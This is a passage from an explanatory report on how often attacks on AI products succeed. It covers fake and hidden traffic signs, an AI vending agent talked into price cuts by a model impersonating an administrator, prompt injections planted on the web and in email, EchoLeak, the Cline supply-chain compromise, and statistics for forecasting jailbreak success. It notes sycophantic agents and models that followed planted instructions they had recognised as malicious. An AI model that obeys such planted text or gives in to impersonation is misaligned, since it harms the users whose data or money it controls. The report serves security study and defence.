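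The rescoring also changed which kind of attack looked more dangerous. The SIB paper presents both a hiding attack and a fake sign. On the model they were built for, the hiding attack's average success rate per frame was about three times the fake sign's, but over a whole approach the hiding attack succeeded 45.1% of the time and the fake sign 87.6%. One published refinement to fake signs raised the average success rate per frame by 22 percentage points, but raised success over a whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

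Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on the four cars, but some of them later did so on other cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They used an image generator to design posters that look like street art or advertising but that sign-reading systems detect as real signs. They tested two commercial systems, driving past each poster ten times and clearing the car's memory between drives. A false speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the display on 97% of drives. The same method had averaged 83.3% in outdoor tests on academic models. The any-moment formula predicts a higher rate on commercial products than on academic models, but both the attack and the cars were different from those in the earlier study, so the result does not isolate the effect of memory.

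Memory also cannot fully explain the results of the hiding attacks. None of them worked on C1, even though it no longer stored a sign that had been out of sight for 20 seconds. Two worked perfectly on C2, which did still store such signs, so those two attacks must have hidden the sign from it at nearly every moment of the approach.

The low speed of the rooftop tests may also have made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. Suppose a car can first recognise a sign at 45 metres and needs a second to memorise it. It has about 20 chances to memorise the sign at 5 mph, but only three or four at 30 mph. By the same formula, an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would hide the sign on about 12% of approaches at 5 mph and 70% at 30 mph. The higher speed would make the fake sign that works 10% of the time less effective, reducing the share of approaches on which it appears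 from about 88% to 30%.

### A real car in 2019

An earlier team at the car-electronics company Harman got much better results against a commercial car, partly because they were more selective about which signs to print. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues altered speed limit signs so that a car would misread them, for example reading 50 km/h as 100. They expected fewer than 5% of their designs to work on a car whose software they could not inspect.

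The team therefore generated about 1,500 designs and showed them on a television screen. They photographed the screen from various angles and distances, then ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to create the designs. It misclassified about 100 designs from more than 90% of the angles at which it correctly classified the original sign. The team chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert. They then drove one car past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h.

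Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The printed signs had already passed the screening, so the 40% is a poor guide to how often a fresh design would work. The team also counted it as a success when the sign reader froze for about a minute, an effect they had not intended and could not explain. They counted it as a failure when the car ignored a sign, whereas in the later study that was the attacker's goal.

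Wang and colleagues printed 12 altered signs, one for each combination of attack, sign type and stand-in detector, and did not screen them for transfer. Two of the six STOP signs fooled C2. That rate, 33%, is not far below the 40% in the desert, but with so few signs the similarity may be a coincidence. A real attacker could also screen designs and would need only one that works.

### A vending machine in an office

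Language-model products have fewer published tests of this kind. One comes from OpenAI, where the AI safety company Andon Labs built an AI-run vending machine for the office. Andon Labs had earlier worked on a similar project with Anthropic. *Project Vend* describes that project, a small office shop that a Claude model ran for about a month. The agent running OpenAI's machine chats with customers on the messaging service Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products.

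The attacker was another AI model, GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained to find attacks by pitting it against other models. It received a description of the vending system and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). It tried out many messages on a simulation of the machine and then attacked the real one, achieving all three goals by impersonating a trusted administrator.

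Success on three goals out of three is an ASR of 100% per goal. The rate per attempt is unknown because the published accounts don't give the number of messages sent to the live machine. The per-goal rate counts a success on the first try the same as a success after 50 failures. The first-try success would pose a greater risk if someone at the company were watching for strange messages, because they would have fewer chances to notice the attack.

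OpenAI's announcement of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), says that the simulation "closely mirrors" the real machine. GPT-Red could also see which tools the simulated agent used in response to each message, such as the one for changing a price. A customer would normally have neither the simulation nor this information. Wallace and colleagues fairly describe the trial as a test with incomplete knowledge of the underlying model and the software around it, but GPT-Red still knew far more than an ordinary customer would.

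### Why the outcomes differed

The most obvious difference is that GPT-Red practised on a close copy of the machine it would attack, while the sign attacks were developed on general-purpose detectors that may have had little in common with the cars' software. Attacks on language models also become less effective when the target changes. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had developed against one of nine models and tried them on the other eight, where they did not always work.

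GPT-Red's attack was also adaptive, though it adapted mostly on the simulation. Wang and colleagues used static attacks, but even an adaptive attacker could have learned little from the cars' displays.

The attacks also had different goals. A price change takes effect as soon as the agent makes it, so that attack had to work only once, like a fake road sign. An attack that hides a STOP sign has to keep working until the car has passed the sign. This difference may matter as much as the quality of the simulation, since the fake signs of Ma and colleagues succeeded on 97% of drives even though the team had no copy of the cars' software to practise on.

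A text message also arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it, whereas a camera sees a printed pattern from changing distances and angles. The vending machine may also have been an easy target. *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs safety report* says that by August 2025 the company had seen "extreme sycophancy" in the vending agents it had deployed, and an agent too eager to please may be easier to talk into a discount.

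No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. The quality of the practice target and the need for only one success seem the most important, because other evidence supports each of them. A useful next test would be to try the published fake-sign attacks on C1 to C4. If they succeeded where the hiding attacks had failed, with the same cars and stand-in detectors, the difference in goals would explain much of the gap.

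### More barriers and more ways in

Computer security specialists have long argued that an attack's success against a bare model is weak evidence that it would work against a product. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) point out that a model is usually a small component of a larger system, and that the other components can stop an attack that would succeed against the model alone. An imperfect defence can still be useful if it makes an attack slow, costly or easy to notice, because many attackers will then give up or get caught.

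Evtimov and colleagues had full access to the code and models of the machine-learning systems they examined, which had millions of users. They found that even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded on the first attempt. They therefore suggested that a system should stop responding to someone who sends several suspicious inputs, much as a bank locks an account after several wrong passwords.

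Eykholt and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a small image classifier. Their attacker could not see the model's weights and had to find a working input by sending many slightly different images. Without a monitor, it succeeded in all 100 trials. They then added a monitor that compared each new image with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if it was suspiciously similar to any of them. With the monitor running, the attacker succeeded in 13 of 100 trials before setting off the alarm. The attacker could evade the monitor by sending harmless images between its probes. This required more images overall, but with enough of them it succeeded almost every time.

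Monitoring would also have been little use against an attacker who practised elsewhere. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, and the researchers developed the sign attacks using detectors on their own computers, so few or none of the failed attempts reached the products. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring slows down only attackers who probe the product itself.

The other components can also create weaknesses. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, the flaws often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. When one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next model processed it anyway, and an attacker who designed such an input could compromise the entire system.

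Eykholt and colleagues describe a similar problem in a commercial email filter from the security company Proofpoint. The filter leaked its model's scores by writing them into the headers of the emails it scanned, a flaw unrelated to how well the model recognised spam. Outside researchers sent it many emails, collected the scores and trained their own copy of the model. They could then use the copy to design messages to get past the real filter.

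The cars' memory for signs protects the driver against a hidden STOP sign, because detecting the sign once is enough, but it also makes a fake sign more effective for the same reason. Similarly, a deceptive message led to a loss because the vending agent could change prices and place orders. Whether a product is safer than the model alone therefore depends on what the attacker wants, and can't be determined by adding up the parts around the model. Test results for one goal may not apply to another.

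### What a product test leaves unknown

The two larger car studies and the vending-machine trial together cover very few products. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by the five brands on their list, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. Cars from the same brand may use different cameras or software, so "at least" seems too strong.

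Three drives per sign is also a small sample. An attack that works on a third of drives would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that more drives would probably have changed little, because each approach already gives the car many chances to recognise the sign and they saw no mixed results. They say they stopped at three because testing one car took over two hours, and 30 drives per sign would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed.

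The researchers could not look inside the products, so they could not say why the attacks worked or failed. They could rule out that the cars had looked the signs up on a map, since the signs stood temporarily on a roof. But they don't know why C2 was easier to fool than many academic models, or why this applied only to STOP signs. Perhaps its maker had tuned it to avoid false alarms, or it used an older model design. Without knowing the cause, nobody can tell which other cars share the weakness.

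The tests also did not measure harm. The car studies recorded what a display showed or what the sign reader output, and a driver who sees the real STOP sign will probably stop regardless of what the display shows. Ma and colleagues did test how a self-driving car might respond, but only in a driving simulator, where their fake STOP sign made the car stop in all ten trials.

Any of these results may also be out of date. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturers but did not publish a retest after a software update. Because the cars are anonymous, outsiders can't easily check whether C2 still misses the altered signs. By the time OpenAI announced the vending-machine result in July 2026, it had disclosed the flaws and new safeguards were being tested.

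An update may not fix a model's weaknesses. Evtimov and colleagues found that replacing a model was often difficult because other code relied on a particular pattern in its outputs. Some systems had to run the old and new models together until the new one had produced enough data, and known weaknesses could persist for a long time. They had more success changing the defences around the model instead, which engineers could do quickly when a new attack appeared.

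## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

A product test shows what a skilled team can do to a system, but not whether criminals will make the effort. Evidence about criminals comes from company logs, searches of the public web and incident reports. These sources show that people do attack AI systems, mostly with crude methods, and that few of these attacks have confirmed victims. They don't yet show what share of attacks succeed.

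### Blurred logos and missing names

Much of the research on adversarial examples relies on gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect a model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including staff from Meta and the security company Norton, asked whether criminals use gradients too. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

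They then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector. A phishing page imitates a real company's website to collect passwords. The detector used several image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms, and it sent any page it could not classify with confidence to human analysts. In July 2022 it sent them 9,174 pages connected with the 40 most popular targets. The team looked through about 4,600 of these and stopped once they had found 100 that someone might have designed to fool the classifiers.

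The attackers used simple tricks on those 100 pages. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16, and some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that attackers had little reason to use elaborate computation when simple methods already worked.

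They admit that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how it was made. The sample was also limited to pages that the detector could not classify with high confidence. A computed attack that worked perfectly would have caused the detector to classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have reached an analyst. The logs are therefore good evidence that simple attacks were common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones were rare.

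The same paper's description of Facebook's spam defences suggests why computed attacks may not have been worth the effort. The system checks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and finally examines the post's content. Researchers usually attack the classifiers used in this last step. A spammer whose post disappears does not learn which check caught it, and may get a different response to the same post the next time. Rapid probing, which many laboratory attacks depend on, looks like automation and fails at the first check. The description covers the system's design but does not include a count of the attacks that got through.

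The paper's third case is a 2021 contest in which people altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners sent only 320 queries, but two people took 42 days to do it. The third-placed entrant, working alone, needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team sent 9,982, apparently using a largely automated attack. Research papers often measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries, but time also matters to criminals, and the winners spent more of it than the third-placed entrant. The winners had planned to copy the detectors by sending many queries, but because the rules rewarded using few, they changed the pages by hand instead, drawing on their knowledge of web pages. The contest is therefore better evidence of how much effort attacks take than of which attacks criminals prefer.

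All three cases predate the wide use of language models. Attackers probably still prefer methods that take little effort, but that is less reassuring now. Fooling a classifier without using gradients takes some ingenuity with images or page code, while an attack on a language model can be a single sentence in plain English that anyone can copy.

### Eight pages in a million

Prompt injections are already on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for 3,963 typical phrases, most of them variations on a command to disregard earlier instructions.

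The main difficulty was false positives. Tutorials, news stories and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases that real injections use, and a careless search finds far more of them than real injections. On Common Crawl, the program flagged 20,350 pages, of which the team confirmed 9,676. It wrongly flagged only about nine pages per million searched, but real injections were slightly rarer, so more than half of its flags were false. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand, a respectable rate in many settings, would have produced 1.2 million false alarms.

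Two reviewers therefore judged whether each matching text was an instruction to a machine or only discussed one. They labelled similar matches in groups and checked samples of each other's work. The team accepted matches in page headers without this review, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. A header is technical information that a server sends with a page and that a browser does not display.

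This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to 285 hosts (roughly, websites), an average of 34 each. One template, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to two hosts. Because a few website owners could change the page count considerably by editing their sites, the number of hosts is a useful second measure. About 11 hosts per million had injections.

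Site operators had put 80.6% of the indirect prompt injections on their own pages. Another 17.6% came from people posting material such as job adverts on someone else's platform, and 1.8% came from users' comments. Only a minority fit the usual picture of the attack, in which a stranger plants text on a page that the victim trusts.

The team ran further searches on Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue internet-connected machines, to learn more about motives. These searches returned only pages that matched the phrases, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are, but they raised the total to 15,387 injections. The reviewers sorted these by apparent purpose, and some had more than one.

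| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive injections were attempts to make models produce junk, and the most common template was a request for random numbers. Only 157 were attempts to run commands, such as one to delete a database. Khodayari and colleagues see the main conflict as one between people who publish on the web and programs that collect their work without permission. A site owner's protest is still an injection to someone whose assistant returns a page of random numbers, but it would be misleading to describe all 15,387 injections as attempted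 crimes.

Many of the injections had been in place for a long time. Among pages with archived copies, 93% already contained an injection three months before the October 2025 crawl, and 66% did a year before. These percentages exclude injections that their authors had removed by October. But when the team checked injections in the body of a page again in January 2026, about 34% seemed to have gone, in some cases because a job advert had expired or a form had changed.

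### When a model reads the planted text

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey these instructions. They randomly selected 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the team read all the answers. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, an attack success rate of 1.6% per run.

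The format mattered more than the model's size.

| Format of the page | Runs that followed the injection | Runs that failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's underlying code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate, 8%, came from the three smallest models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that marks a passage as invisible or as a comment. Without this sign that it does not belong, the planted sentence looks like part of the article.

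Errors account for only a small part of the difference between formats. Some HTML pages and full server responses were too long for some of the models to process, so a run could fail before the model could follow the injected instructions. Excluding the failed runs raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. Headers may distort the comparison more, because text in a header reaches the model only in the full server response. If some of the 100 injections came from headers, their runs in the other three formats contained no attack, and the true rates for those formats would be higher.

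The two closed-source models pointed out the injected text in about a quarter of their runs, compared with about 5% for the smallest models. In six runs across the experiment, a model identified the injected instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The 1.6% should not be read as the chance that an injection on the web will work, because the sample counted each distinct wording once, whether it appeared on one page or on thousands. The models had no tools and were only asked to summarise, so an injection could at most spoil a summary. The attacks were also weak, since about 99% of the injections in the collection simply told the model to drop its current task. They were not adapted to a particular model, as the attacks behind CAISI's 81% hijacking rate were. The web experiment is useful for measuring how models handle the injections that people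 had planted by late 2025, but attackers could quickly write better ones.

### A rise from an unknown base

In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl in *AI threats in the wild*. It searched for a similar list of phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and finished with a human review. Again, most of the initial matches were harmless discussions of the subject.

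The confirmed injections included pranks, requests to add context to a summary, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away. One page directed AI readers to a second page that never finished loading. A smaller number of injections were malicious. Some of these tried to steal data or delete the files of anyone using an assistant to read the page, but they looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

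Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google treats this as an upward trend, and it may be one, but the published figures are not enough to establish that. Google does not report the number of cases, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive's monthly editions also vary between two and three billion pages, so unless Google adjusted for size, a larger edition could account for the whole increase.

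Google's reasons for expecting growth are more persuasive than the percentage. Attackers used to gain little from hijacking an assistant because it couldn't reliably do much, but agents that can send mail or spend money are better targets. Automation is also making attacks cheaper. Google is still predicting what attackers will do, though, and the web pages show only that some people have started experimenting.

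### What the searches could not find

Both searches found crude attacks, partly because they looked for well-known phrases. That method misses injections in other languages, in images or in wording that nobody has catalogued, and attackers who want to get past a filter have good reason to avoid known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on the company's own internet data and describes cases in which the planted text was disguised or changed dynamically. It does not estimate how common these cases are.

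Common Crawl also contains only public pages. It leaves out private email, shared documents, calendar invitations and most social media, and these sources make up much of what a company's AI assistant reads. An attacker who wants one company's secrets would do better to send an email than to publish a web page and wait. The rate of eight pages per million therefore can't be used to estimate the share of emails or documents that contain an injection.

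A public server can show different things to different visitors. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported on a developer whose agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal work, the service began returning errors, some of which contained instructions for the agent to provide the user's login name and public IP address, the address of the project's code and the agent's own operating instructions.

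The developer found that this text came back only when a request carried the exact string identifying Alibaba's tool. A slightly different string produced an ordinary error, so a crawler would never have seen the injection. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but Alibaba Cloud then acknowledged it. The company described it as a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning such prompts. The developer's agent sent nothing, there is no evidence that any other agent did, and the company has not said whether it received any data.

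### Flaws without victims

News reports often call an attack "real-world" when researchers have demonstrated it on a real product, even if no criminal is known to have used it. The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a vulnerability that the security firm Aim Labs found in Microsoft's Copilot. An outsider could send an employee a single email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal information to the outsider. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack got past several of Microsoft's defences, including a classifier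 built to detect prompt injections.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it. Both companies said they knew of no affected customers. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a database of software flaws, Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. The description is accurate in that the affected product was in real use, but it could easily lead someone counting crimes to include a flaw with no recorded criminal use.

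When an attack is designed to go unnoticed, a lack of known victims is weaker evidence that there were none. The researchers' email also told Copilot not to cite it as a source, so an employee whose data had leaked would have seen a normal answer. Microsoft could search its own records for signs of the attack, and presumably based its assurance on such a search, but outsiders cannot repeat the check. CISA made its entry three days after the flaw became public, leaving little time for others to produce evidence.

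Demonstrations like this have become common. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside a web browser, and one team poisoned an agent's memory. The frequency of such reports depends on both how many researchers are looking for weaknesses and how weak the products are, so it is a poor guide to how often criminals attack.

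### An attack with victims

The February 2026 compromise of Cline, an AI coding assistant, reached real users. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the problem to 21 December 2025, when the company set up a Claude model to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the model could run commands on the machine that processed it. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a report's title to make the model run their code, and from there reach the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions of its software.

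The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. The company did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the bug-sorting system within half an hour, but while replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used the exposed credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, everyone who installed this version also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they had not asked for.

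*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that Khan had put his test code where others could see it before he announced the flaw. The attacker found the code, used the prompt injection against Cline's bug-sorting model and stole the credential. Cline confirms the flaw and the misuse of the credential, but says only that an attacker could have carried out the injection. The evidence that an injection started the attack is good, but weaker than the evidence that the credential was misused.

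The damage was slight, though an attacker with the same access could have published something much more harmful. Cline compared the unauthorised version with the previous one and found no change except the added installation of OpenClaw, and it says nobody gained access to user data. Microsoft's security researchers noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026), which is independent evidence that the software reached people's computers.

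Events like the Cline attack are awkward to count. One successful injection exposed everyone who installed the tool in those eight hours, but it would count as a single success in an ASR. The attacker also needed a bug-sorting system that shared storage with the release system, a company that left a warning unanswered for more than five weeks, and a mistake in replacing a credential. A test of the Claude model alone would have found at most the first step. A researcher had already done the hard part, so the attacker had little to add, which fits well with Apruzzese and colleagues' view that attackers take the easiest route.

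### Tools for sale

Since the middle of 2026, more signs have appeared that criminals are trying to make money from prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The text is evidence of intent, but proving that there was a victim would require a record of a payment that an agent made because of it.

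Some criminals are selling prompt injection tools to others. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) describes research by the security company Proofpoint, which found people developing, refining and advertising these tools on closed criminal forums. The tools hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations, and cost $150 a month, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also reports that criminals are building tools to target AI agents.

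A subscription at that price suggests that some sellers expect repeat customers. If the tools work, they offer two of the attractions that Lukošiūtė and Swanda list, low cost and little need for skill. But an advert doesn't show that the tool works on current products or that anyone has bought it or used it successfully, and some sellers may be cheating their buyers. The adverts are most useful as a warning that email and calendars, which the web searches could not cover, are among the intended routes of attack.

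Attackers can also reach agents through add-ons called "skills", which people share in public collections and many agents can load to gain new abilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills and found tens of thousands that were suspicious and thousands that were plainly malicious. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 10,000, the malicious share is between 0.2% and 1.1%. That is hundreds of times the share of web pages on which Khodayari and colleagues found an injection of any kind, including harmless ones. The two studies used different methods and definitions, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap that large makes it plausible that installing a random skill is riskier for an agent's owner than having the agent read a random page. The harm depends on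 how many people installed the malicious skills, which these figures don't measure.

News coverage of attacks on AI products also includes incidents in which the attacker used AI as a tool, and these should be counted separately. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, December 2026) describes an AI agent that tried to steal cloud credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity blocked the attempt, but related attacks reportedly obtained credentials from two other companies. The case is evidence of what criminals can do with AI, but counting it would inflate any estimate of how often they attack AI products through the model.

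### Why there is no exploited share for AI

Security companies can estimate how many known flaws in ordinary software attackers exploit. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck put the share that attackers exploit near 1.4%. For 100,000 flaws, that would be about 1,400.

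This figure is not a good basis for assuming that criminals will use about one in seventy of the attacks that AI researchers publish. Calculating such a share requires a list of flaws and a reasonably reliable way to find out which ones attackers have used, and neither exists for AI.

An ordinary software flaw is usually a mistake in a particular piece of code. It gets an identifying number and a record of the affected products and versions, and a corrected version removes it. Most weaknesses in language models are harder to separate. Khodayari and colleagues sorted their injections into 363 templates, nearly all of which exploit models' tendency to obey text they were only supposed to read. These could be counted as 363 flaws or as one, and the choice would greatly change the share of flaws counted as exploited. Jailbreaks pose the same problem, because a developer can train a model to refuse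 one wording while a slightly different wording still works.

EchoLeak did get an identifying number, because it depended on specific faults in a specific product, but the standard record fits it badly. In November 2026 the database still showed an EPSS score of about 7%, which is an estimate of the chance of seeing the flaw exploited within the next 30 days. EPSS is most useful for software that customers run themselves, because many are slow to install fixes. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft had fixed the flaw for everyone more than a year earlier.

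Finding out which attacks criminals have used is harder still. Attempts to exploit ordinary software often leave recognisable traces, such as a malformed request or a known malicious file, and thousands of organisations watch for them. A prompt injection is text, and the evidence that it worked may be a conversation that only the AI provider can see. The provider may not recognise the attack, or may prefer not to disclose it. The victim may notice nothing odd, as with EchoLeak, or may attribute a strange answer to the model's ordinary unreliability.

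The 1.4% figure does not measure risk either. It counts a flaw that one attacker used once the same as a flaw that criminals used against a million computers. It also includes only detected exploitation, and attackers may still exploit some of the newer flaws. An equivalent figure for AI would have the same defects, so even a good one could not replace a count of attempted and successful attacks.

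Traceable bait could provide such a count. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and credentials that would alert the researchers if anyone used them. Outsiders opened some of the addresses and used some of the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). The experiment tested for leaks from AI services, not whether models obey planted instructions. But because the researchers knew how many secrets they had sent, they could in principle calculate what share outsiders used.

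The same method would work for prompt injection, and some website owners already use a version of it. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections, on 18 hosts, that serve as traps for AI bots, typically by instructing an agent to contact a particular address. Every agent that obeys leaves an entry in a log. If the owners also counted the AI agents that visited without obeying, they could calculate an ASR per visit for deployed agents on the open web without guessing the number of attempts. This ASR would apply to only one harmless kind of instruction, and agents that disguise themselves as ordinary visitors would distort it.

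## Forecasting failures at the scale of deployment

Logs can record only the attacks that have already happened. Before a release, a developer must predict what will happen over millions of uses from perhaps a few thousand test results. If an attack works once in 100,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts will miss it 99% of the time, but a million attempts on the released product will produce about ten successes.

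### What zero successes can rule out

If an attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding on each of *n* independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tester makes *n* attempts and none succeeds, the upper 95% bound on the true success rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 failed attempts the bound is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 successes in a million attempts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million attempts without a success.

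Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model and its tests. Citing it, the news site The Decoder reported that prompt injections against browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. This is a good result, but the bound still allows a true success rate of up to 2.3% of scenarios. Even that figure assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will meet, and attackers don't choose their web pages at random.

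The bound also describes only the average success rate. If that average is 0.1%, one request in a thousand might always succeed while the rest never do, in which case an attacker gains nothing by retrying. Alternatively, every request might have a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt, and an attacker who keeps retrying will eventually succeed with all of them.

### Repeating the same request

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test with few attempts to forecast the effect of many. Its method, SABER, gives each forbidden request its own chance θ of succeeding on any one attempt. It models how these chances vary between requests with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When α is well below 1, many requests have chances close to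 zero.

A request with chance θ resists *N* independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)<sup>*N*</sup>. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that still resist:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\int_0^1 f(\theta)\,(1-\theta)^N\,d\theta=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

Here *f*(θ) is the height of the Beta curve at θ, which is proportional to θ<sup>α−1</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>β−1</sup>, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When *N* is large, the last fraction is close to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, so the resisting share shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−α</sup>. Dividing the share at a large *N* by the share at a tested number of attempts *n* cancels the constant in front, which leaves

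$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 20% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts, and α is 0.4. Each tenfold increase in attempts then leaves about 40% of the remaining requests without a success. The share with no success falls from 80% at 100 attempts to 32% at 1,000 and 13% at 10,000, so the forecast for ASR@10,000 is 87%. If every request had the same chance of success, that chance would be 0.22% per attempt, and practically all requests would succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts. The Beta forecast is lower because the easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are harder than average.

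The shortcut works well only when *n* is large compared with β. A Beta distribution with α = 0.4 that gives exactly 20% at 100 attempts has a β of about 134. At 10,000 attempts, the full formula then gives 82%, while the shortcut gives 87%. Feng and colleagues propose adding β + (α − 1)/2 to each number of attempts, and the corrected shortcut also gives 82%.

To estimate α and β, the tester tries each request *n* times and finds the values that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. A simpler method in earlier work took each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success. That method treats a request that failed in all 100 attempts as one that will never succeed, although under the zero-failure bound its chance could be up to 3% per attempt. It therefore tends to underestimate risk.

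A larger α means that success rises faster with repeated attempts. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its formulas and data are clear. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM, an attack in which a trained model adds text to the request, and 0.37 for an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals. The fitted curves imply that ADV-LLM succeeds on about 27% of requests at the first attempt and the random changes on about 15%. By 15 attempts, the random changes had the higher success rate, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Ranking the attacks by single attempts would therefore have put ADV-LLM first, although the random changes are more dangerous, at least when an attacker can repeat the attack.

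### How good the forecasts were

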